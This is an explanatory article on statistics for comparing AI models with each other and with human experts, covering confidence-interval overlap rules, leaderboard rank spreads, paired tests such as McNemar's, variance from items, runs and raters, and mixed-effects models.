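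A reader who has only a chart can use a rule that Cumming proposes for two independent 95% intervals. The difference is significant at about the 0.05 level if the intervals overlap by no more than half the length of one arm, where an arm is the distance from the score to the end of its interval. If the arms differ in length, the reader uses their average. If the intervals don't overlap, the p-value is about 0.01 or less.

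The rule is slightly strict. With equal bars and large samples, an overlap of half an arm corresponds to p = 0.038, and p reaches 0.05 at an overlap of 0.59 of an arm. In the running example, A's and B's arms average 5.6 points and the overlap is 3.2 points, or 0.57 of an arm. A reader who applies the rule strictly would therefore call the difference not significant, although the test gives p = 0.048. When a result is this close to the boundary, it is better to do the calculation.

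Cumming found the rule accurate enough when each sample has at least ten observations and neither interval is more than twice as long as the other. Comparisons with experts often violate those conditions, because the interval for a handful of experts is much wider than the interval for a model that answered hundreds of questions. The rule also assumes independent samples, so it doesn't work for two models that answered the same items.

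Before applying any rule, a reader has to find out what the bars represent. Many charts use bars of one standard error, which are drawn the same way as 95% intervals but are about half as long. For these, Cumming's rule is that the gap between the bars should be at least one average standard error. When the bars only touch, the p-value is 0.16, so a reader who mistakes them for 95% intervals will badly overstate the evidence.

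Another option is to draw shorter error bars, so that two intervals separate when the difference is significant. If the standard errors are equal, each bar should extend 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives an 83.4% confidence interval. A's interval then runs from 56.1% to 63.9% and B's from 48.0% to 56.0%, so they narrowly separate, which agrees with the test. Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of how ecologists compare samples, support using 84% intervals to approximate a test at the 0.05 level, 94% for 0.01 and 76% for 0.10.

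Cumming objects that readers will mistake such bars for 95% intervals, whatever the caption says, and will then be overconfident about each individual score. That seems a serious drawback for a chart that people copy into slides without its caption. The 83.4% level is also correct only when the standard errors are equal and the scores are independent. If one standard error is three times the other, the intervals need a level of about 88%. A developer comparing two systems can avoid both problems by giving the difference and its 95% confidence interval on the chart or in its caption.

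### Why one error bar per model isn't enough on a leaderboard

Leaderboards show dozens or hundreds of models, and readers compare whichever two interest them. Each model has one error bar, but the standard error of a difference depends on the pair. Wang describes two similar models, B and B′, and a very different baseline, A. Because B and B′ tend to fail on the same questions, much of the chance variation in their scores cancels in a comparison between them, but not in a comparison of either with A.

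Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3 points, the correlation between the scores of B and B′ is 0.9, and the correlation between the scores of A and B is 0.2. By the general formula, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points for B and B′ but 3.8 points for A and B. A 4-point gap would be strong evidence of a difference between B and B′ but almost no evidence of one between A and B, so no single length for B's error bar can be right for both comparisons.

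Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes in late November (Arena, 2026). The site uses a Bradley-Terry model, which converts head-to-head votes into one score per model. Wang notes that combining all opponents in this way loses information specific to a particular pair.

Since November 2025, Arena has also published a "rank spread", the range of ranks a model could plausibly have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In other words, Arena converts scores to ranks by checking which intervals overlap. In mid-November 2026, the top of Arena's table looked like this:

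| Place | Developer | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1526 | 1516 to 1536 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | Google | 1522 | 1517 to 1527 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1511 | 1505 to 1517 | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1507 | 1501 to 1513 | 3 to 10 |

The intervals of the second and third models just touch, so under Arena's rule either could be ahead. An unpaired test of their 11-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.006. Rounding in the published figures could raise that to about 0.02, which is still below 0.05.

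Arena goes further and calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition, the second and fourth models are tied because each could be third, though it is very unlikely that both are. Their score intervals don't overlap, and the p-value for the difference is about 0.0002. A reader choosing between these two models should ignore the tie and look at the scores.

Strictness is justified on a leaderboard, though, because 427 models form about 91,000 pairs, and testing each at the 0.05 level would produce many false differences. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) recalculated the ranks of 45 models from an earlier Arena dataset. They tested the difference for every pair, allowing for the correlations between scores, and applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Their rank ranges matched Arena's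 for about half the models and were wider for the others.

The method based on difference tests found fewer differences than the overlap rule because it corrects for multiple comparisons. Each model is compared with 44 others, and the correction requires a z-score of about 3.25 for the first of those comparisons, whereas two equally long intervals stop overlapping at a z-score of 2.77. Arena's rule is therefore too strict for a reader comparing two particular models, and often a little too lenient for one who wants 95% confidence in a model's whole range of ranks.

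*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if a confidence interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero, and it widens the intervals to cover all the comparisons of interest at once. Someone choosing between two models named in advance needs only the ordinary interval for the difference. Arena's open-source ranking code already calculates the correlations between scores, so the site could let visitors pick any two models and see that interval.

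## Pairing scores on the same items

A and B answered the same 300 questions, but the unpaired test doesn't use that fact. Wang describes one model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. Last year's questions may have been easier, so part of the gap could be luck. If both models take the same exam, neither gets easier questions, so the same 10-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference.

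A paired analysis uses this by comparing the two sides item by item. For A and B, it lowers the p-value from 0.048 to about 0.009 without adding any questions.

### How shared items cancel out luck

Some questions are hard for nearly every system. When two systems take the same test, the number of hard questions it happens to contain shifts both scores in the same direction. The gap between the scores therefore varies less from one set of questions to the next than it would if each system answered different questions.

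The full results for A and B look like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| A wrong | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 156 | 144 | 300 |

If A's successes were independent of B's, both systems would be right on about 94 questions (60% of 52% of 300). They are both right on 126, so to some extent the same questions are easy for both.

To get the paired standard error, the analyst subtracts B's mark from A's on every question. The difference is +1 on the 54 questions that only A got right, −1 on the 30 that only B got right, and 0 on the other 216. The average difference is (54 − 30)/300, or 0.08, which is the same 8-point gap as before. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The squares are 1 on 84 questions and 0 on the rest, so the variance is 84/300 − 0.08², or 0.2736. Then:

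paired standard error = √( variance of the differences / n )

This gives a standard error of √(0.2736/300), or 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the unpaired test. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 2.1 to 13.9 points instead of 0.1 to 15.9. An unpaired comparison would need about 540 questions per system to be as precise.

The general formula for the standard error of a difference, √( sA² + sB² − 2 × r × sA × sB ), gives the same number, where r is now the correlation between A's marks and B's marks across the questions. For right-or-wrong marks, r is the share of questions both got right minus the product of the two scores, all divided by √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB)). For A and B, that is (0.42 − 0.312)/0.245, or 0.44. With standard errors of 2.83 and 2.88 points, the formula gives 3.0 points. If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference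 by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it.

### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong marks there is an even simpler test, which uses only the 84 questions where exactly one system was right. Statisticians call these discordant pairs. If A and B are equally good, each discordant question is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss, and the expected split is 42 to 42. The actual split is 54 to 30. McNemar's test divides the gap between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

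z = (54 − 30) / √(54 + 30) = 24/√84 = 2.62

The p-value is 0.009. Dividing the 8-point lead by its paired standard error gives a slightly different z-score of 2.65, because McNemar's test calculates the variance as if there were no true difference.

The questions on which the systems agree don't affect the test result. If A and B had both answered 10,000 more questions correctly, z would still be 2.62, but A's lead would be only 0.2 points. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the difference along with the test.

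The exact version of McNemar's test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. The continuity-corrected version approximates that probability after subtracting 1 from the gap between the counts. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For A and B, the exact p-value is 0.012 and the mid-p value is 0.009.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how these versions behave in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. The exact test's actual rate averaged 2.0%, so it missed more real differences than a 5% limit requires. The simple formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it had almost as much power as the simple formula. Fagerland and colleagues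 advise against ever using the exact and continuity-corrected versions.

AI evaluators seem not to have taken this advice. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing language models that uses the exact version for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected version for more. The exact version can hide a real difference on small tests, but the choice of version hardly matters on large ones. *VeriContest* (2026), a programming test with 1,006 problems, uses the exact version and still finds that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its end-to-end task (p = 0.00007).

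Small tests can also produce fragile positive results. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which compares models on medical exam questions, warns that a significant result can rest on a handful of discordant questions, which only one of the two models answered correctly. If there are six and the same model answered all of them correctly, the exact p-value is 0.03. If the other model had been the correct one on one of the six, the p-value would be 0.22.

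Even in a small test, pairing can reveal differences that separate error bars obscure. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) had six models judge the same 30 legal cases and measured how often each model's verdict flipped after a change to the input. The models' confidence intervals overlapped substantially, but McNemar's test gave p-values below 0.05 for the two comparisons the paper relied on most. Only one of the two remained significant after correction for the number of pairs tested.

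### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

A paired permutation test can handle partial credit, which McNemar's test can't, and it needs no formula for the standard error. If the two systems are equally good, it shouldn't matter which mark on each item belongs to which system. The analyst swaps the two marks on each item with probability one half, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that are at least as far from zero as the real one. For right-or-wrong marks, swapping affects the average difference only through the discordant items, so the result matches McNemar's exact test.

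The paired bootstrap produces a confidence interval for the difference between two systems' scores. The analyst repeatedly redraws the items at random, allowing repeats and keeping both systems' marks for each item together, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) uses 2,000 redraws to compare two models that answered the same 2,000 questions.

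Which method is suitable depends mainly on the marks:

| Type of result | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong marks | McNemar's test |
| Partial credit on many items | Paired standard error or paired t-test |
| Partial credit on few items | Paired permutation test |
| A score that is not an average over items | Paired bootstrap or permutation test |

An F-score is an example of the last type. It balances misses against false alarms using totals for the whole test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives similar guidance and stresses that two systems' results are paired only if both ran on the same items. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run both again.

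Wang shows mathematically that the paired standard error, the bootstrap and the coin-toss test give nearly the same answer for an ordinary average on a large test. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling or the score is complicated.

### From Miller's advice to Wang's measurements

The statistics of pairing are decades old, but current advice on using them for language models largely follows Miller. Miller recommends analyzing question-level differences whenever two models answered the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free". Developers should publish a table with the difference between the models (8.0 points for A and B), its standard error (3.0 points), its confidence interval (2.1 to 13.9 points) and the correlation between the two models' marks (0.44).

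Miller illustrates the benefit with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, compared on three tests. The only statistically significant difference is Galleon's 2.5-point lead on a test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought looks like the better model because it leads on the other two tests, and by wider margins.

One of Miller's examples understates the gain from pairing. For a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, it gives the reduction in variance as one third, but Miller's formula gives one half.

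How much pairing helps in practice depends on how similar real models are. Wang measured this with millions of question-level results, covering more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. The standard error of the difference between two models turned out to be quite predictable. For models with similar scores, it is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

standard error of the difference ≈ √( p × (1 − p) / n )

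An unpaired test would make it 1.41 times as large. For A and B, the rule gives 2.8 or 2.9 points, depending on which score is used, and the true figure is 3.0.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which each question has its own probability of a correct answer, the same for both models, and most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With the distribution Wang fits to the data, the variance of the difference is p(1 − p), half the unpaired value. The rule is therefore equivalent to assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores.

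Pairing gains little when models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test, because their marks are then nearly independent. Wang's evidence comes only from tests of correctness, so it may not apply to safety tests that measure, say, how often a model deceives its user.

Wang's example of the possible gains is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, for models that score about 50%:

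| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging each model's scores over many answers to every question works especially well with pairing. Pairing cancels most of the luck in the choice of questions, and much of the remaining noise comes from inconsistency in the models' answers, which averaging reduces. The last column shows how large an observed difference must be to reach significance. A true difference of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

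### Pairing a model with people

If a model and human experts worked on the same items, an evaluator can pair their scores in the same way. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the AI and the humans handled the same 58 simulated cases. Two raters scored each consultation without knowing whether it was the AI's. The researchers averaged the ratings for each case, subtracted the human average from the AI's, and ran a paired t-test on the 58 differences.

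*GDPval* (2025) is a test built from real occupational tasks. On 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabeled human and model work for the same request. Each task gives a win, a loss or a tie, and an analyst can treat the wins and losses like the discordant pairs in McNemar's test.

Pairing usually helps less when a model is compared with people than with another model, because people and models tend to find different questions hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the difficulty of exam questions for 21 models with their difficulty for students. The correlation was 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and only 0.13 for questions from the US medical licensing exam. Of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. *Revisiting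 Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also finds little or no positive correlation between difficulty for models and human measures of difficulty on most datasets.

*From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports some contrary evidence, a correlation of 0.87 between the pass rates of AI systems and students on programming exam problems. But its p-value of 0.012 is so high for such a strong correlation that there must have been only a handful of problems.

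These figures describe difficulty averaged over many models or people. Single marks are noisier, so the correlation between one model's marks and a small panel's will usually be lower. For most comparisons with experts, 0 to 0.4 seems a reasonable range. If the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of 0.2 reduces the standard error of the difference by 11%, compared with 29% for a correlation of 0.5. Pairing on items doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which experts happened to take part.

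Experts often answer only the questions in their own field. Suppose one expert scores 70% on an easy set and another scores 30% on a hard set. If the model scores 85% on the first set and 45% on the second, it leads by 15 points on both, even though the experts' scores are 40 points apart. The evaluator should therefore score the model separately on each expert's questions and analyze the differences between the model's scores and the experts'.

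*Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) compares each participant with the models only on the questions both answered, and counts a win for a model if its error was smaller on more than half of them. Counting wins discards the size of each difference in error, so it is better to keep the differences themselves. If several experts answered the same question, the model's one answer to it is counted several times, and the analysis has to account for that repetition.

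Unlike a model, a person can't answer the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Evaluators therefore can't average out one person's inconsistency by repeating an item, though they can recruit more people per item. They also can't measure uplift by giving someone the same task first without the model and then with it, because the person will have learned from the first attempt.

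Researchers can give each person different tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without. Half the participants start with the model and half without it, so that practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Each person's score with the model minus their score without it is one paired difference. Medical researchers call this a crossover trial. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, warns in its handbook about carry-over, in which the effect of the first condition persists into the second and usually makes the measured effect too small. For example, someone who learns a technique from the model will still know it after losing access. If carry-over is likely, separate groups are safer, even though they need more people.

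Expert time is expensive, so a model may answer 300 questions while the experts answer only 100 of them. The safest solution is to compare their scores on those 100. This discards some information about the model, but it guarantees that neither side had easier questions.

Using all the data can give a more precise estimate than using only the shared questions. If the model answered n questions and the experts also answered m of them, the correlation term in the paired standard error formula is multiplied by √(m/n). Suppose the model scores 60%, the experts score 52%, and the correlation is 0.2. The standard error of the difference is 6.3 points with only the shared questions and 5.4 points with all the questions.

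In *The performance of the partially overlapping samples t-tests at the limits*, Derrick, Toher and White (2019) tested methods for such data in simulations. A version that allows unequal variances kept the false-positive rate close to 5%, even when only one side had extra items. With a version that assumes equal variances, the rate reached 22% in one scenario. Both versions require items to be missing at random. If the experts skipped the questions that looked hardest, only the shared questions give a fair comparison.

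The correlation estimate is uncertain when few items are shared. Pomponio, Fosdick and colleagues (2023), in *Mistaken identities lead to missed opportunities*, studied a related problem in surveys taken before and after a training course, where only some answers can be matched to the same person. They estimated the correlation from the matched answers, chose a cautiously low value, and applied it to all the data. In simulations with 50 people, half of them matched, this method detected a modest effect 46% of the time, compared with 29% for a paired test on the matched people alone and 15% for an unpaired test on everyone.

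### When a report omits the item-level results

Item-level results are sometimes available elsewhere. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes Every Eval Ever, a public store of such results for 165 models on 36 tests. But 59% of model pairs have no test in common, so a reader often can't pair their scores.

If a report gives the p-value of a paired test but no confidence interval, a reader can often calculate the interval. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows how to do this for McNemar's test. Suppose a report on A and B gave only the scores, the number of questions (300) and a p-value of 0.009. That p-value corresponds to a z-score of 2.61. Since z is the difference between the discordant counts, here 24, divided by the square root of their sum, the sum must be (24/2.61)², or about 84. The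 counts are therefore 54 and 30, and the reader can fill in the rest of the table and calculate the confidence interval.

Hirji and Fagerland applied this to a study of 60 matched pairs of patients with severe sepsis, in which 70% of those with a fungal infection died, compared with 50% of those without one. The study reported a p-value of 0.023 but no interval for the difference. They recovered discordant counts of 20 and 8, and an interval of 3.5 to 37 points. To use the method, one must have a reasonably precise p-value and know which test produced it, though they consider it acceptable for other tests if there are more than 50 pairs and the data aren't too lopsided.

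Without a paired p-value, the reader has to assume a correlation. Cochrane recommends borrowing one from a similar study or choosing one by reasoned argument, and in either case trying several values to see whether the conclusion changes. For A and B, the results would be:

| Assumed correlation | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4.2 | −0.3 to 16.3 | 0.059 |
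| 0 | 4.0 | 0.1 to 15.9 | 0.048 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.9 to 15.1 | 0.027 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 14.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 to 13.0 | 0.002 |

The scores limit this range. With 180 and 156 right answers out of 300, the number of discordant questions must be between 24 and 264. The correlation must therefore lie between −0.78 and 0.85, and the standard error between 1.6 and 5.4 points. Negative correlations are unlikely between two language models but possible between a model and experts with opposite strengths. For two models with similar scores, Wang's rule suggests a central value of 0.5.

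Chandrahas shows how much the assumption can matter. The analysis used a published table of nine models' scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The table had no question-level results, so Chandrahas used unpaired tests and corrected for all 36 comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas rightly calls three an upper bound, because a paired test would probably be more sensitive. A correlation of only 0.2 between models' results on the same questions would make all three gaps significant, so the scores are better evidence for the published order than the unpaired tests suggest.

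Assuming zero correlation is therefore usually cautious when a developer claims a difference. It is not cautious when a developer cites a non-significant result as evidence that a new model is no worse than the old one. If B were the new model and the scores measured safety, an unpaired test would make its 8-point decline look borderline, while the paired test would give fairly strong evidence that safety had got worse.

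## Counting the variation from items, people, runs and graders

Pairing removes much of the chance variation from which questions a test contains, but other sources remain. A model may answer the same question differently on another run, a new panel of experts may be stronger or weaker, and a new grader may be stricter. Collecting more of one of these does little to reduce the uncertainty from the others, so a study with thousands of answers can still be imprecise if they come from five cases, six people or one grader.

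### Repeated answers to the same questions

Miller splits the variance of a model's marks into two parts, which correspond to Wang's data noise and prediction noise. The between-item variance comes from differences in difficulty, and the within-item variance from answers that change from run to run. If the model answers each of n questions K times, and its mark on a question is the average of those K answers, then:

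variance of the score = ( between-item variance + within-item variance / K ) / n

Miller works through a right-or-wrong test on which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that some questions are nearly impossible for it and others nearly certain. The between-item variance is then 1/12. For a question with a chance of success x, the variance of a single answer is x × (1 − x), which averages 1/6 over all the questions. The two add up to 1/4, the usual p × (1 − p) for a score of 50%. On a test with 300 questions, repeated answers would help as follows:

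| Answers per question | Variance removed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2.4 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.0 points |
| 6 | 5/9 | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 1.7 points |

Repeated sampling can remove at most two thirds of the variance here, because it has no effect on the between-item part. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to a question, repeats remove even less. Miller advises stopping once the within-item variance divided by K is much smaller than the between-item variance.

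New questions reduce both parts, so they are better than repeated answers when an evaluator can get them. In Miller's example, 1,200 answers give a standard error of 2.0 points if they are four answers to each of 300 questions, but 1.4 points if they are one answer to each of 1,200. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, for more wordings of the prompt.

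A common mistake is to pool all the answers and treat them as independent. With 100 answers to each of Miller's 300 questions, this would give n = 30,000 and a standard error of 0.3 points, when the true figure is 1.7 points.

Some evaluators try to avoid run-to-run variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Miller advises against this. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. In the uniform example, this triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is just as uncertain as before. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances of success run evenly from one third to 1. On tests where the model answers immediately, without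 reasoning first, evaluators can instead record the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which is as good as an unlimited number of repeats.

### Many runs on few items

Running a model 1,000 times on ten questions like Miller's measures its performance on those questions almost exactly. But the result still has a standard error of 9 points as an estimate of its performance on other questions of the same kind. In the extreme case, a comparison on a single task, such as the RNA comparison retested later, gives no information about how results vary between tasks.

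Published error bars often apply only to the specific tasks tested. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 tasks at a computer's command line, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Messing reanalyzed 22,198 runs by 17 models. On the leaderboard, the intervals don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap alone doesn't show that two models are equal, but the original intervals were too narrow to support a claim about command-line work in general.

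Messing estimates that the harness shifts a model's score by about 3.5 points relative to other models. If that is right, the choice of harness alone gives a comparison of two models under one harness a standard error of about 5 points, however many tasks they attempt. OpenAI acknowledged a narrower problem in its GPT-5 system card, which Messing quotes. It calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

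### Adding the experts

A comparison with experts has further sources of variation. Suppose J experts each answer the same I items once, and the model answers each item R times. If the items are independent of one another (the next section deals with items that aren't), the variance of the difference between the average human score and the model's score is:

item variance / I + people variance / J + run variance / (I × R) + residual variance / (I × J)

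- The item variance is how much the true gap between experts and model varies from item to item. Difficulty that both sides share cancels out.
- The people variance is how much the experts' true overall scores differ from one another.
- The run variance is the within-item variance of the model's answers.
- The residual variance is what remains in a single human answer, including lapses of attention and one expert's particular knowledge of one item.

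The variance between people is divided only by the number of people. If experts' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, six experts contribute a standard error of 10/√6, or 4.1 points, and 36 experts contribute 10/√36, or 1.7 points. These figures are the same whether each expert answers 20 items or 2,000.

To see how the terms combine, suppose the item variance is 0.16, the people variance 0.01, the run variance 0.10 and the residual variance 0.15. These values are invented but plausible for right-or-wrong questions that are difficult for experts and models for different reasons.

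| Items | Experts | Model runs per item | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 points |
| 100 | 36 | 1 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 36 | 1 | 2.3 points |

Ten times as many model runs barely reduce the standard error, although runs are usually the cheapest data to collect. Ten times as many items reduce it more, but with six experts it can't fall below 4.1 points.

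A reader who has each expert's score can estimate part of this directly by dividing the standard deviation of those scores by √J. The estimate combines the people term and the residual term without separating them, so on a short test the experts will look more different from one another than they really are. With 20 items and the variances above, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 13 points instead of 10.

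The claim determines which terms belong in the sum. A claim that the model beat these six virologists doesn't need the people term, and a claim about these particular items doesn't need the item term. As Messing summarizes it, NIST's guidance on statistical models treats accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of questions as separate quantities to estimate.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

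Statisticians call a factor fixed if the levels in the study are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand for a larger population. Treating items as fixed and then drawing a conclusion about items in general is the fixed-effect fallacy, a name from a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, trace the point back to Coleman in 1964. Language researchers adopted Clark's advice decades ago, but social psychologists paid it little attention until Judd, Westfall and Kenny repeated the warning in 2012.

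Frossard and Renaud illustrate the fallacy with a deliberately silly experiment. Many laboratories each choose some pictures of landscapes and houses, and participants press a key as soon as they see a landscape. The researchers test whether people react faster to pictures whose computer files have an even number of bytes. Whether the number is even or odd can't affect reaction times, but in any set of pictures, the landscapes with even-sized files will by chance be slightly easier or harder to recognize than those with odd-sized files. With enough participants, almost every laboratory will find a significant effect, with half finding faster reactions to even-sized files and half to odd-sized ones.

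Recruiting more participants makes this worse because it gives a more precise measurement of an accidental difference between the chosen pictures. Judd and colleagues showed that the false-positive rate can approach 100%.

The same thing happens when an evaluator compares experts with a model on a small set of items. With the same invented variances, if the two sides are equally good over the whole population of items, one side will typically be ahead by about 9 points on a random set of 20 items because the set happens to suit it. With 36 experts and 100 model runs per item, a test that omits the item term has a standard error of only 2.3 points, so it would give a significant result about 62% of the time instead of 5%.

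### Crossed random effects

The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which treats the difference between the experts and the AI system as a fixed effect and the people and items as random effects. The people and items are crossed because each person answers many items and many people answer each item. Software estimates the variance of each random effect from the data and uses the estimates to calculate the standard error of the difference. Unlike the simple formula, the model also works when experts have skipped some items.

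Including items as a random effect isn't enough if it's the wrong kind of random effect. A random intercept lets some items be harder than others for everyone. A random slope also lets the gap between experts and AI vary from item to item, which is the variation that the item term measures. An analysis with only a random intercept repeats the fallacy because it assumes that the gap is the same on every item.

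The choice of analysis can change results a great deal. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI reviews of scientific papers with human ones. When the researchers averaged each reviewer's results for each paper and paired them, the top-rated human reviewer was more often factually correct than GPT-5.2, with a p-value of 0.046. When they analyzed individual review comments with a random intercept for each paper, the p-value fell below 0.001. They attribute this to the greater statistical power of the second analysis. That may be part of the reason, but the second analysis also assumes that the gap between the reviewers doesn't vary from paper to paper, so the paired result is safer for a claim about papers in general.

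Frossard and Renaud describe a psychology study of makeup preferences and hormone levels whose authors retracted it solely because they had used random intercepts where the data needed a more complex structure. Adding every possible random effect isn't the answer either, because both overly simple and overly complex structures gave unreliable results in Frossard and Renaud's simulations.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, show what happens when researchers reanalyze a published result with items as random. In a 2021 experiment, people who received an AI system's advice scored higher than both the AI alone and people alone on three tasks. The new analysis asks whether the advised people's lead over the better of the two would hold on other items of the same kind:

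| Task | Items | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying book reviews | 50 | 3.6 points | 1.0 to 6.6 |
| Classifying beer reviews | 50 | 4.8 points | 1.0 to 7.2 |
| Law school admission questions | 20 | 4.2 points | −2.1 to 9.9 |

The experiment had 1,621 participants, but the law school result is uncertain because it rests on 20 questions, and the AI was wrong on only seven of them. The data are too limited to show whether this result generalizes. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that it does not, but the estimated lead is about as large as on the other tasks.

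### How radiologists handle the same problem

Radiology researchers have long faced this problem when comparing two ways of making or reading scans. Their standard solution is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several doctors (the readers) each judge the same patients (the cases). According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, 25 to 100 patients with the disease and 25 to 100 without it. *G4 & the balanced metric family* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration often recommends this design for new technologies and favors many readers because their abilities vary.

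Each reader rates how likely each patient is to have the disease. The usual score is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a reader gives a higher rating to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. An AUC is calculated from all of a reader's cases together, so researchers can't analyze it case by case.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out the widely used Obuchowski–Rockette model, which treats each AUC as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the test, an effect of the reader, an interaction between the two, and an error. The errors are correlated because everyone sees the same patients. If J readers each use both tests, the model implies:

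variance of the difference = (2/J) × [ T + E − C1 + (J − 1) × (C2 − C3) ]

T is the interaction variance, which measures how much readers differ in their response to the change of test, and E is the error variance. The Cs are covariances between errors: C1 for one reader using both tests, C2 for two readers using the same test, and C3 for two readers using different tests. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2 × (C2 − C3). This remainder comes from the choice of patients, so only adding patients can reduce it. The analysis therefore supports conclusions about both new readers and new patients.

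The reader effect doesn't appear in this formula because each reader uses both tests, and a generally good reader does well with both. The design therefore suits studies of AI assistance, where the same doctors work with and without the system. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, used this design with both readers and cases as random effects, and found a modest improvement in AUC but no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. When a study instead compares an AI system with doctors, no doctor is on both sides of the comparison, so the full variation between doctors stays in the difference and the study needs more doctors for the same precision.

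### A physician comparison with five cases

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. One experiment used five cases about managing a patient's treatment. The physicians' results came from an earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which randomly assigned 92 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. The 46 without it, who could use conventional resources such as internet search, had a median score of 34%, compared with 89% for o1-preview. The estimated difference was 48.4 points (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5).

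An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), shows where that interval comes from. It used the same five cases but only one model response to each, and reported a difference of 49.0 points with an interval of 31.7 to 66.3. The researchers collected three responses per case for the later version, and the interval shrank by a factor of 1.71, close to √3, although they had added no cases.

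The earlier version describes a mixed-effects model with a random intercept for each case and another for each person's attempts, but it mentions no term that lets the size of the gap vary between cases. The interval therefore covers new responses from o1-preview to these five cases and new physicians similar to the 46. It doesn't cover new cases, as a claim about "management reasoning" would require.

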